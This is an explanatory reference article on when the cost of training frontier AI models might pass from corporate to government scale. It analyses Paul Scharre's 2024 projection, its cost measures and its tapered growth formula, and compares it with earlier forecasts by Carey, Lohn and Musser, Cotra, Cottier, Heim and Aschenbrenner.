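# When the cost of training frontier AI would pass from corporate to government scale

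## What does the forecast say, and what counts as the cost of training?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, as OpenAI's GPT-4 was when it appeared in March 2023. Training them takes very large amounts of computation on specialised chips, and the cost of that computation has risen steeply since the mid-2010s. If it keeps rising, it will eventually exceed what even the richest companies can pay, and only large states will be able to afford the most capable models. There could then be very few actors at the frontier, for example the United States, China and the European Union.

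In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), Paul Scharre, executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, projected when training costs might exceed what corporations can pay. He assumed that a large corporation could raise tens of billions of dollars a year for training if the payoff were sufficient. On his main projection, training costs "begin to exceed the level currently affordable by large corporations" only in the "mid- to late 2030s", and then "shift into the realm historically only possible by major governments". Scharre compares future costs with what companies could spend when he wrote, and doesn't account for AI revenue increasing that amount.

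Scharre's date depends on an assumption he calls arbitrary, that the growth of training costs slows a little every year as they approach what companies can afford. He presents the curve "merely to illustrate, in a general sense" what such a slowdown would do, not as a prediction, and he describes the uncertainties as massive. Without the slowdown, his figures have training costs passing the corporate limit in the late 2020s, so the assumption delays the crossover by most of a decade.

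### What a training run is, and why it costs more each year

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During a training run, the developer feeds the network text or other data, measures how far its output is from the correct continuation, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This repeats across trillions of words and word fragments. All of it is arithmetic, so researchers measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

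The number of operations (FLOP) in a training run depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are, how much of that speed the run achieves in practice, and how long it lasts. For example, 25,000 chips that each perform 100 trillion useful operations a second for 90 days carry out about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Scharre puts the GPT-4 run at a similar size, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using an estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI training.

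Developers pay for larger runs because larger runs have, on the whole, produced better models. Researchers have found scaling laws, by which a model's error on data it has not seen falls smoothly as the network, the dataset and the computation grow. Scharre cites work by David Owen, who found that results on individual tests change much less regularly with scale than averages over many tests, which follow a fairly smooth curve. A better model does not always need a larger final run, however. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used around 100 times more training computation for each numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which took less than the earlier GPT-4.5.

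The cost of a training run equals the number of operations it uses divided by the number of operations a dollar buys. Because chips improve, cost grows more slowly than computation. Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. If it doubles while computation grows fourfold, the cost doubles. On a logarithmic scale, growth in cost equals growth in computation minus growth in price-performance.

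Scharre calculates the growth of costs by subtraction, rather than measuring it directly, because developers seldom publish what they paid. He finds that the cost doubles roughly every ten months before any slowdown. The calculation leaves out better algorithms, which reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. They make last year's capabilities cheaper to reproduce, but in his projections developers at the frontier use the gain to build a stronger model rather than to spend less.

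### Three measures of cost

"The cost of training" can refer to at least three different sums. Suppose, for example, that a developer spends $10 billion to build a cluster, meaning the chips and the buildings and power supply they need. The developer expects the cluster to last four years and uses all of it for three months to train one model.

The chips are still usable when the run ends, so the run uses up only part of their value. A three-month run takes one sixteenth of the four years over which the chips are amortized, and one sixteenth of $10 billion is $625 million, or about $0.6 billion. This is the amortized hardware cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. It excludes earlier experiments and failed attempts.

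The result depends on how the hardware cost is spread over time. The simple proportion comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), which assumed that hardware lasts two years. On that assumption, the example run would cost $1.25 billion. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) depreciated the hardware at the rate at which newer chips improve, about 28% in the first year, and then added electricity. By their method, the example run would cost roughly $0.8 billion before electricity if it began as soon as the cluster was ready. They estimated $40 million for GPT-4. They also priced runs at public cloud rental rates, which gave figures about twice as high on average.

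A second measure is the cluster cost, which is the full $10 billion in the example. The developer has to find that money before the three-month run can start. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times their amortized figure for the run. They consider amortized cost a better guide to the economics of training and deploying models over a long period, but would use purchase cost to judge how much capital a newcomer would need.

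Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes a firmer line in Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* (2024). He considers it a mistake to cite the rental value of a few months' computing, because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for three months and the developer also needs the machines for experiments, failed runs and other models. He estimates that the GPT-4 cluster cost about $500 million. One of his two calculations assumes 25,000 chips at a dollar an hour each for two to three years, which comes to between $440 million and $660 million. His estimate is meant to include power and buildings, yet it is lower than the $800 million from Cottier and colleagues, which covers only chips, servers and networking. Both figures are outsiders' reconstructions, and the gap between them gives some idea of how rough such estimates are.

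The annual compute budget is everything a developer spends on computation in a year, including experiments, training and serving users. In the example, the cluster alone accounts for $2.5 billion of it, and the final run takes a quarter of that. Real developers have spent a smaller share on final runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Some of those experiments are "derisking runs", trials that prepare for the final one. Yearly spending has since grown, and according to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing for all purposes in 2026.

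All three measures leave out salaries. When Cottier and colleagues included research staff in the development costs of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, staff pay, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the total.

The measures can also grow at different speeds. Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and developers have economic reasons to keep runs to about nine months or less. A nine-month run on the hypothetical cluster would have an amortized cost of $1.9 billion, three times the earlier figure, even though the developer had bought no more chips. Once runs stop getting longer, their length will no longer add to the growth in amortized cost.

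### One run set against a year's spending

Scharre's forecast combines two of these measures. His cost curve shows the cost of the final training run alone, in 2022 dollars, starting from an Epoch AI estimate of $50 million for GPT-4. His corporate limit covers "annual training costs", and he supports it with what large companies spend in a year on research and capital investment. The lines cross when a single run costs as much as a company could spend on training that year. But the company must also pay for the experiments that make the run possible, so it would reach its limit earlier, when the run and the experiments together cost that much.

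A like-for-like comparison therefore puts the crossover earlier. How much earlier depends on how much a developer spends beyond each final run, and there is little evidence on this. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model, including the final run, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final run alone, based mostly on models from 2020 to 2022. The OpenAI estimate for 2024 implies a factor of ten, but it covers all of the company's research rather than the development of one model.

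A factor of four is two doublings, and a factor of ten is a little more than three. While costs double every ten months, these factors move the date by between twenty months and just under three years. In Scharre's slowed projection, each doubling eventually takes two years or more, and the same factors then move it by roughly four to seven years.

Scharre acknowledges in an appendix that a complete development effort costs more than its final run. He notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a figure of $100 million for GPT-4, which may include earlier experiments. He also shows that his results hardly change if the starting cost is wrong by a factor of two, since that is only one doubling. But the gap between the cost of one final run and that of a year of training and research can be several times larger.

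Aschenbrenner projects much higher costs than Scharre, mainly because he counts the cost of the whole cluster rather than a single training run. Both start from GPT-4 in 2022, project almost the same growth in computation, a little over threefold a year, and assume similar progress in hardware. For 2026, Aschenbrenner projects that the largest cluster will cost tens of billions of dollars, while Scharre's projection without a slowdown puts the final run at $1.5 billion. Nearly all of this difference comes from their starting figures, which are $500 million for Aschenbrenner's cluster and $50 million for Scharre's run. By around 2030, Aschenbrenner projects that the largest cluster will cost more than a trillion dollars.

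Cluster cost also matches Scharre's limit imperfectly. A company can pay for a cluster over more than one year and later use the machines to train other models or serve customers, so charging the full price to one year's training overstates the annual cost. The closest counterpart to "annual training costs" is the part of the annual compute budget that goes to research and training. A forecast of that spending would need its own starting figure and growth rate, and outside researchers have less data on yearly budgets than on individual training runs.

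### Being able to pay and being willing to pay

The cost curve extends what companies have chosen to spend, while the corporate limit describes what a company could spend. Epoch AI treats the dollar cost of past training runs as a sign of how much developers are willing to pay, which has so far been well below what they could afford. Scharre writes that many leading laboratories could have afforded larger runs in 2024. He suggests that they were limited instead by the supply of chips, the difficulty of making tens of thousands of them work together, and a shortage of high-quality data.

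In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought money was not the main obstacle to building training clusters. Developers were looking for electricity, land and permits, and he expected companies to invest as long as they believed the returns would justify it. Scharre likewise treats tens of billions as available only "if there was a sufficient payoff".

Unlike an aircraft carrier, a frontier model has no fixed specification, so its cost depends on how much developers choose to spend. If every developer decides that a $20 billion run would not earn its money back and stops at $5 billion, then the most capable model costs $5 billion to train, and the crossover does not happen, however much money the companies have. If they instead expect very large revenues, they may find more money than the limit allows for, which would also delay the crossover. Governments, too, may choose to spend less than they can. Scharre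 considers hundreds of billions of dollars a year possible for the largest states, but leaves open whether any of them would see enough strategic value in a model to spend it.

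## How is the mid-to-late-2030s date worked out?

Scharre's calculation needs only the cost of training GPT-4, the growth of computation, the improvement in price-performance and a rule for the slowdown.

### The inputs

Scharre dates the $50 million cost of GPT-4's final training run to 2022, when OpenAI finished training the model. The run used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a dollar bought about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations.

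GPT-4 used about ten times as much computation as the typical large model of 2022, and no developer announced a model of similar or greater size until Google presented Gemini Ultra in December 2023. Scharre chose GPT-4 because he wanted to project the cost of the most expensive model of each year. But his growth rate comes from the trend through large models in general, so he assumes that the leading model will stay about as far above the trend as GPT-4 was. If the leading model fell back to the trend, it would cost about a tenth as much, and at a constant rate of growth the crossover would come about 32 months later.

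Scharre bases the growth of computation on Epoch AI's data for large models trained between 2015 and 2023. The computation used to train them doubled every 7.0 months. Epoch AI also calculated a doubling time of 6.3 months for notable models of all sizes since 2010, but Scharre uses the slower rate because he is interested in the cost of the largest models.

The remaining input is how fast price-performance improves. Scharre assumes it doubles every 2.1 years, based on Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which covers 47 chips used for machine learning. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* gives a longer doubling time of 2.5 years for general-purpose graphics chips. Machine-learning chips have since improved faster than Scharre assumed. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds a doubling time of 1.7 years from early 2023 to the end of 2025. On its own, this faster improvement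 would slightly slow the growth of costs.

### From computation to cost

In 25.2 months, computation doubles 3.6 times, which makes a run about twelve times larger. Over the same period, chips improve enough to halve the price of each operation. The run therefore costs about six times as much as before, which is 2.6 doublings. Dividing 25.2 months by 2.6 gives one doubling of cost every 9.7 months. The same subtraction in terms of doublings per month is:

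1/7.0 − 1/25.2 = 1/9.7

Each year, the computation used for training grows by a factor of 3.3 and the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.4, so the cost grows by a factor of about 2.4. Scharre gives a 95% confidence interval of 7.3 to 13.5 months for the cost's doubling time.

The subtraction assumes that nothing else about the price of training changes. Developers would have to keep using about the same share of each chip's theoretical speed and spreading its purchase price over about the same number of years. If they used their chips more fully, each operation would cost less even without better hardware, and the cost of training would rise more slowly than the calculation implies.

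### Growth at a constant rate

If the cost doubles every 9.7 months, then t years after 2022 it is:

cost = $50 million × 2^(12t/9.7)

For 2030, t is 8. Eight years contain 9.9 doublings, which multiply the starting cost by about 950 and give $48 billion. Scharre rounds this to $50 billion. His figures for the whole period are:

| Year | Cost of final training run | Computation (FLOP) | Computation relative to GPT-4 |
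|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $280 million | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 10 times |
| 2027 | $3.6 billion | 8.0 × 10²⁷ | 380 times |
| 2030 | $50 billion | 2.8 × 10²⁹ | 13,000 times |
| 2033 | $600 billion | 1.0 × 10³¹ | 500,000 times |
| 2036 | $8 trillion | 3.5 × 10³² | 17 million times |

Dating the crossover requires a specific figure rather than a range like "tens of billions", and in an appendix Scharre uses $20 billion as the estimated limit. That is 400 times the cost of GPT-4, or 8.6 doublings, which take almost exactly seven years. Counting from the start of 2022, the cost passes $20 billion around the start of 2029.

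The choice of limit makes little difference to the date when costs grow this fast. The cost passes $50 billion early in 2030 and $100 billion before the end of that year, so a company with five times as much to spend would reach its limit less than two years later.

Scharre calls the current trends unsustainable. Under the same formula, a single training run would cost more than $23 trillion by about 2037, his figure for the gross domestic product of the United States.

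### Growth that slows every year

Scharre models cost growth as slowing gradually, rather than continuing at full speed and then stopping abruptly at a ceiling. The doubling time for costs starts at 9.7 months in 2022 and lengthens by 1.5 months each year, reaching about 13 months in 2024, 22 months in 2030 and 31 months in 2036.

Scharre gives this rule and the resulting costs, but no formula. The formula below and the dates calculated from it are this reference's own.

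After t years, the doubling time in months is 9.7 + 1.5t. The cost is then doubling at a rate of 12/(9.7 + 1.5t) times a year. Adding up this rate continuously from 2022 onwards (integrating it) gives the total number of doublings, which is 8 ln(1 + 0.155t). The 8 is 12 divided by 1.5, the 0.155 is 1.5 divided by 9.7, and ln is the natural logarithm. The cost is therefore:

cost = $50 million × 2^(8 ln(1 + 0.155t))

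The results agree with Scharre's published figures to within rounding:

| Year | Doubling time | Cost according to Scharre | Cost from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 13 months | $220 million | $223 million |
| 2027 | 17 months | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 2030 | 22 months | $4.3 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 2033 | 26 months | $12 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2036 | 31 months | $30 billion | $30 billion |

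The taper changes the growth from exponential to a power law. The formula can be rearranged as $50 million × (1 + 0.155t)^5.55, where time is no longer in the exponent. Under exponential growth, the cost always takes the same time to multiply by a given factor, but under this power law each such increase takes longer than the one before. The cost first rises 47-fold, from $50 million to $2.3 billion, in six and a half years. The next 47-fold increase, to about $109 billion, takes thirteen years and ends in mid-2041. At a constant rate, each would take four and a half years.

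On the tapered curve, the cost passes $20 billion in the second half of 2034, $30 billion in 2036, $50 billion at the start of 2038 and $100 billion at the start of 2041. "Mid to late 2030s" therefore corresponds to a corporate limit of roughly $20 billion to $50 billion. These dates are based on a cost of $50 million at the start of 2022, and starting from the middle of that year instead would make each date six months later.

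The exact limit matters much more when growth tapers than when it is constant. Costs then take more than six years to go from $20 billion to $100 billion, so two people who accept the taper but interpret "tens of billions" differently could name dates several years apart.

The taper slows the growth of cost much more than the growth of computation. At a constant growth rate, a run about 1,000 times the size of GPT-4's would arrive in 2028 and cost around $10 billion. With the taper, Scharre projects that it would arrive in 2030 and cost just over $4 billion, because chips would have had two more years to improve. From about 2032, cost doubles more slowly than price-performance, so better chips add more to the growth of computation than higher spending does.

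### How much depends on the taper

Scharre calls his assumption of an extra 1.5 months a year arbitrary. He did not fit it to data or derive it from company finances. In another appendix, he tests what happens if the doubling time lengthens by 0.5, 1.0 or 2.5 months a year instead. The table below shows his projected costs and the years in which each version passes three possible limits. The years are again this reference's own calculations, using the same formula with a different taper.

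| Months added to the doubling time each year | Cost in 2030 | Cost in 2036 | Passes $20 billion | Passes $50 billion | Passes $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 billion | $8 trillion | 2029 | 2030 | 2030 |
| 0.5 | $16 billion | $400 billion | 2030 | 2032 | 2033 |
| 1.0 | $7 billion | $80 billion | 2032 | 2034 | 2036 |
| 1.5 (main projection) | $4 billion | $30 billion | 2034 | 2038 | 2041 |
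| 2.5 | $2 billion | $8 billion | 2041 | 2049 | 2056 |

With a limit of $20 billion, the crossover could fall anywhere from 2029 to 2041, depending on how many months of taper Scharre assumes each year, and he offers no evidence for that number. Half a month less per year than in his main projection moves the crossover up to 2032, while one month more delays it until the 2040s.

The slowdown also starts earlier than his explanation suggests. He expects growth to slow as costs approach the limit, but the doubling time in his rule depends only on the year. It begins to lengthen in 2022, when a training run cost about $50 million, or 1/400 of $20 billion. By 2027, the cost takes 17 months to double, although a run still costs only $1.2 billion, which a large technology company could easily afford.

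Most of the delay comes from this early slowing. If the cost of a run kept doubling every 9.7 months until it reached $5 billion in 2027, and the doubling time only then began to lengthen by 1.5 months a year, the cost would pass $20 billion in early 2029, about three months later than with no slowing. It would pass $100 billion around the start of 2032. For the cost to pass a $20 billion limit as late as the mid-2030s, growth has to slow while training is still cheap compared with what companies could spend, or slow much more sharply later on.

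Longer lead times could also cause such an early slowdown, even without a shortage of money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing scale adds about a year to lead times, though it applies this mainly to a developer's total stock of computing power rather than to single training runs. Scharre's rule ties the delay to the calendar instead of the scale of computing.

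Using the tapered curve to date a crossover has another problem. If corporate budgets slowed the growth, we would expect spending to level off below the limit. Scharre's curve is a power law, which never levels off, so it eventually passes any limit and reaches amounts that he says companies could not currently afford. Spending could follow the curve that far only if the money came from somewhere else. He suggests that governments could run their own projects or subsidise a few companies, or that AI revenue could let companies spend more. If AI revenue paid for it, the corporate limit itself would have risen, and passing the old one would not put training out of companies' reach.

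### If chips stop improving

In both projections so far, the price-performance of chips keeps improving at the same rate indefinitely. Scharre also considers a scenario in which these gains begin to slow in 2027 and end completely by 2035, which has about the same final effect as an abrupt stop around 2031.

The dates come from Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, which models how fast graphics chips (GPUs) can become if engineers can no longer shrink transistors once they reach roughly the size of a single silicon atom. It forecasts that chips of the current type will reach their maximum speed between 2027 and 2035. Scharre, however, needs a forecast of speed per dollar. Epoch AI's researchers told a reader on the forum LessWrong that they had wanted to forecast this but found it hard to estimate how prices would develop. Speed per dollar could keep improving after chips stop getting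 faster if they become cheaper, for example as manufacturers recover the cost of their factories.

Scharre presents the scenario as one plausible case, not a prediction. He notes that better packaging, more specialised chips or a new kind of computing could keep progress going beyond the mid-2030s. He also cites energy-efficiency research suggesting that current chip technology may not reach its fundamental limit until the mid-2040s.

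Scharre combines the hardware limit with the tapered cost curve. Projected spending stays the same, but from the late 2020s each dollar buys less computation than it would if chips kept improving. In the table, the figures with continued improvement were calculated for this reference from his inputs, and the figures with the hardware limit are his own.

| Year | Cost of final training run | FLOP if chips keep improving | FLOP with the hardware limit |
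|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $220 million | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 2027 | $1.2 billion | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2030 | $4.3 billion | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | 1.9 × 10²⁸ |
| 2033 | $12 billion | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 8.1 × 10²⁸ |
| 2036 | $30 billion | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2.1 × 10²⁹ |

By 2036, the same $30 billion buys about a sixth of the computation it would have bought if chips had kept improving. The run is still about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, rather than about 60,000 times. In Scharre's projection, better algorithms then provide most of the further progress. He assumes that they halve the computation needed for a given level of performance every 8.4 months, whatever happens to hardware. He admits that this may be wrong, since researchers might find improvements more slowly if they had less computing power for experiments, or more quickly if they focused more on algorithms.

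The hardware limit does not change the crossover date, because Scharre's tapered projections fix the cost first and derive the computation from it. Worse chips can therefore only make the models smaller. His constant-growth projection, by contrast, derives the cost from the growth of computation.

Developers might not accept smaller models. They would have to pay about six times as much, or roughly $180 billion, to make the 2036 run as large as it would have been if chips had kept improving. If computation kept doubling every 7.0 months after chips stopped improving, the cost would also double every 7.0 months, faster than in any of his central projections. A halt in hardware progress could therefore bring the crossover forward if developers were willing to pay for the extra chips.

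## What did other forecasters predict, and how have their dates fared?

Scharre reviews five earlier attempts, published between 2018 and 2023, to predict when AI training would become unaffordable. Each forecaster took a starting cost, applied a growth rate and looked for the year when the result would pass some limit. Their dates run from the early 2020s to 2040, and the earliest have already passed.

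### Two forecasts from a very fast trend

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than tenfold each year. The total increase was 300,000-fold, from the image-recognition network AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Two of the forecasts estimate how long anyone could pay for growth at that speed.

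The first forecast came from Ryan Carey, in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018). He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including about $3 million for the final run and the rest for the experiments before it. The final run would have cost $35 million at Google's public cloud prices, but Carey thought Google's own costs were about a tenth of those prices. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had said that the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects used it too.

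Carey then allowed for the price of computation, which was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, depending on the period he looked at. He concluded that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He made a small error in this step, subtracting the price trend from 0.97, the number of years computation took to grow tenfold, instead of from 1.03, the number of tenfold increases per year. The correct result is 1.05 to 1.3 years, which would bring his dates forward by three to six months.

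Carey set the limit for private companies at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on research and development in a year. He set the limit for the US government at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the share spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. The trend would reach the private limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government limit in five to six. Scharre gives the corresponding dates as 2021 to 2022 and 2023 to 2024. Counting from July 2018, when Carey published, puts the private limit slightly later, between early 2022 and early 2023.

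Even a new kind of chip that made computation a thousand times cheaper would have extended the trend by only three to four years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to last five more years on existing hardware. Carey called this bold, because he estimated that companies would have dropped out before then and governments could have kept up for at most another year.

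Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They counted only the cost of the training run itself, at the prices Google charged cloud customers for its AI chips. They started from the trend line instead of an actual model. On that line, a training run at the end of 2021 would have cost more than $450 million.

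With chip prices held constant, the projected cost of a training run passed the $3.5 billion cost of the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory, in October 2022, and the $13.25 billion cost of finding the Higgs boson in May 2023. By October 2024 it exceeded about $450 billion, the cost of a year of the Apollo programme at the same share of today's economy, and in June 2026 it passed US GDP. Better chips delayed the GDP date only slightly, to November 2026 if computation per dollar doubled every four years and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

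Lohn and Musser also compared the trend with the supply of chips. On that trend, by the end of 2025 a single model would have needed every AI chip in the world's data centres for three years. They noted that a tenfold error in their chip count would move that date by only one year.

### The growth rate failed, but the argument held

Actual costs came nowhere close to these projections. Under Carey's projection, the cost of the largest experiment would reach $20 billion in 2022 or early 2023. GPT-4, trained in 2022, cost $100 million by Altman's figure, which is 200 times less. The gap in computation was smaller. GPT-4 used about 130 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, while the trend implied about 7,000 times as much by the spring of 2022.

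Lohn and Musser's trend line puts the cost of a training run in 2024 at $450 billion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $500 million that year on the final training runs of all its released models combined. June 2026 has also passed, and the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to computing of every kind in 2026 is less than 0.25% of US GDP.

Both forecasts were meant to show that the trend could not continue, because if it did, a training run would soon cost more than anyone could pay. Carey presented his figures as upper bounds and said growth might stop much earlier. Lohn and Musser thought it "highly unlikely" that anyone would spend a year's GDP on one model, and expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest.

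The trend had already broken before Lohn and Musser wrote CSET's *AI and Compute*. According to the forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the computation used in the largest training run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. A run on the trend line would by then have needed about 100 times the computation of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Lohn and Musser had noticed the slowdown too. *AI and Compute* estimates that a trillion-parameter model would cost about $19 million to train, which would have put it a year behind the trend if a developer had released it in October 2021.

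The conclusion was therefore right, but money had little to do with the break in the trend. GPT-3 cost perhaps $5 million to $12 million, a tiny fraction of what Amazon or Google could spend. Part of the explanation is that the trend line ended on an exceptional model, AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's later data show it far above other systems of its time, and a line that ends on such a point will look steeper than the growth that follows. An affordability limit like this gives the latest date by which growth must slow, but it is little help in predicting when or why growth will actually slow.

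Lohn and Musser also expected progress to depend much more on better algorithms and skilled researchers than on large increases in computation, and they advised governments accordingly. That prediction has held up less well. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in the year their brief appeared, used nearly 70 times as much computation as GPT-3. Almost two years after the brief, Lohn (2023) reported in a follow-up, *Scaling AI*, that further gains would come from larger investments in current methods, though with sharply diminishing returns.

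Researchers soon revised the growth rate. Scharre cites a 2022 study by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, who found that the computation used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, and about every ten months for the largest models since late 2015. With more data, Epoch AI revised the figure for large models to 7.0 months, which Scharre uses. Within about five years, the estimated doubling time for the largest models had gone from 3.4 months to 10 and then to 7.

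Carey's forecast and Scharre's constant-growth projection are about seven years apart, but they agree to within a few months once they use the same growth rate and measure the same cost. In Carey's forecast, cost doubles every four to five months. If it doubles every 9.7 months instead, as in Scharre's projection, Carey's $10 million grows to $20 billion in the spring of 2027, around five years later than he predicted. If the calculation also starts from his $3 million for the final run alone, the date becomes late 2028. Scharre's projection passes $20 billion around the start of 2029.

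### Three forecasts with slower growth

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast spending on AI training as one input to a larger model of when AI might transform the economy. According to Scharre, she expected the most expensive training run to cost between $300 million and about $1 billion by 2025. She thought technology companies could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one model by about 2040 if the economic incentives were strong enough. In the long run, she expected even governments to spend no more than about 1% of a large country's GDP.

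Scharre calculates that this forecast implies a doubling roughly every two years. At that rate, $1 billion in 2025 grows to about $180 billion in 2040, and $300 million grows to about $54 billion, so only the top of the forecast's range comes near "hundreds of billions". The forecast gives no date for a corporate limit, but it passes $20 billion between 2033 and 2037, depending on the starting figure. Scharre's own tapered curve slows to the same two-year doubling in the early 2030s.

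Cotra's figure for 2025 has held up well. When she made the forecast, the largest language model had cost around $5 million to train, so she was predicting at least a sixtyfold increase in five years. Epoch AI's estimate of $500 million for OpenAI's final runs in 2024 suggests she had the right order of magnitude. Her forecast for the years after 2025 is harder to judge because it depends on a slowdown she assumed would begin around then.

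In Epoch AI's 2023 study of training costs, Ben Cottier calculated two dates for when training would cost $233 billion, or about 1% of US GDP in 2021. He took this threshold from Cotra. It is more than ten times the $20 billion threshold that Carey and Scharre use for companies, so his dates are closer to the point at which training would strain a government.

Cottier made what he called a naive extrapolation from Minerva, a Google model for mathematical problems and the most expensive in his data at $3.27 million. He multiplied its cost by about 3.1 each year, the rate he had found across 124 systems of all sizes since 2009. He projected that the cost would pass $233 billion in 2032, with a 90% confidence interval from 2031 to 2036.

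His best guess was 2040, with an interval from 2033 to 2062. He started from a cost of $380 million in 2025 and assumed growth by a factor of only about 1.6 a year, or a doubling every 18 months, the rate he had measured for 25 large models since late 2015. He warned that the adjustments behind this forecast relied partly on intuition. He also noted that the slow rate could not last if the cost of smaller systems kept growing at the faster rate, because they would soon cost more than the large ones.

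One of Cottier's growth rates now looks too high and the other too low, since the later study by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues put the growth in cost at about 2.4 times a year since 2016. His naive forecast also started too low. He published in January 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, whose final run cost at least ten times as much as Minerva's. If he had started from $50 million, the same growth rate would have taken him past $233 billion around 2030. His figure of $380 million for 2025, by contrast, is close to the figure of about $415 million that Scharre's tapered formula gives for that year.

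Lennart Heim, who worked on computing policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, forecast in June 2023 that the cost of one training run would exceed US GDP in the mid-2030s if current trends continued. He started from $9 million for PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022. To get from there to $23 trillion by 2035, costs would have to roughly triple every year. Heim, too, meant this as a reason to expect the trend to end. Meyer (2024) reports his view that a model would need to be very capable before anyone spent even 1% of GDP on training it (*The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*).

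Some of these forecasts draw on others. Cottier borrowed his threshold from Cotra, and cited both her work and the CSET brief to support his expectation that growth would slow. Scharre used Cottier's method of subtracting chip improvements. Several of the forecasters expect a slowdown, but their agreement is weaker evidence for one than if each had reached that view separately.

### Faster forecasts

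Some forecasters in 2023 and 2024 expected much higher costs much sooner. In August 2023, Amodei, by then chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. Whether the first prediction came true depends on what he meant by cost. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 together cost less than $1 billion, but its computing for research and development cost several billion dollars, so the full development of a model could well have cost more than $1 billion.

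Meyer also describes an Epoch AI projection in which the hardware cost of the most expensive run reaches $140 billion by 2030, nearly three times Scharre's figure for constant growth. Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, called it "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". At the time, he estimated that cost was growing roughly threefold a year, with computation growing fourfold and efficiency by a factor of 1.3. Scharre's annual growth factor is 2.4. Over eight years, threefold growth leads to a cost about six times as high as growth at Scharre's rate.

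Aschenbrenner projects the highest cost of these forecasters, a trillion dollars for a cluster by around 2030. His figure of tens of billions of dollars for 2026 is compatible with OpenAI's computing budget for this year, although that budget also pays for serving users.

Bruegel (2024), a think tank in Brussels, projects that training one frontier model could cost billions of dollars by 2030, and that AI hardware worldwide could cost more than $1 trillion by the mid-2030s. Aschenbrenner expects a single cluster to cost as much as Bruegel projects for all the world's AI hardware, and about five years earlier. A headline that mentions a trillion dollars by the 2030s could refer to one cluster or to AI hardware worldwide.

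The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that investors cannot keep funding growth at its current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Costs would pass $20 billion at about that time in Scharre's projection without a taper. Unlike Scharre's tapered projection, the post expects growth to continue at full speed until funding runs short.

### The dates side by side

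The forecasters chose limits ranging from $20 billion to the whole of US GDP, so their published dates are hard to compare. The last column of the table therefore shows when each projection passes $20 billion, recalculated from its own inputs. The growth rates for Heim and Aschenbrenner are implied by their starting costs and dates.

| Forecast | What the cost covers | Starting cost | Growth in cost per year | Published limit and date | Passes $20 billion |
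|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | Final run and earlier experiments | $10 million in 2018 | 5 to 8 times | $20 billion in 2022–23, $200 billion in 2023–24 | 2022–23 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Final run | $300 million to $1 billion in 2025 | 1.4 times | Hundreds of billions by about 2040 | 2033–37 |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Final run at cloud prices | $450 million at the end of 2021 | 8 to 12 times | US GDP in 2026–27 | 2023 |
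| Epoch AI (Cottier), 2023, naive | Final run | $3.3 million in 2022 | 3.1 times | $233 billion in 2032 | 2030 |
| Epoch AI (Cottier), 2023, best guess | Final run | $380 million in 2025 | 1.6 times | $233 billion in 2040 | 2034 |
| Heim, 2023 | Final run | $9 million in 2022 | About 3 times | US GDP in the mid-2030s | 2029 |
| Scharre, 2024, constant growth | Final run | $50 million in 2022 | 2.4 times | Tens of billions in the late 2020s | 2029 |
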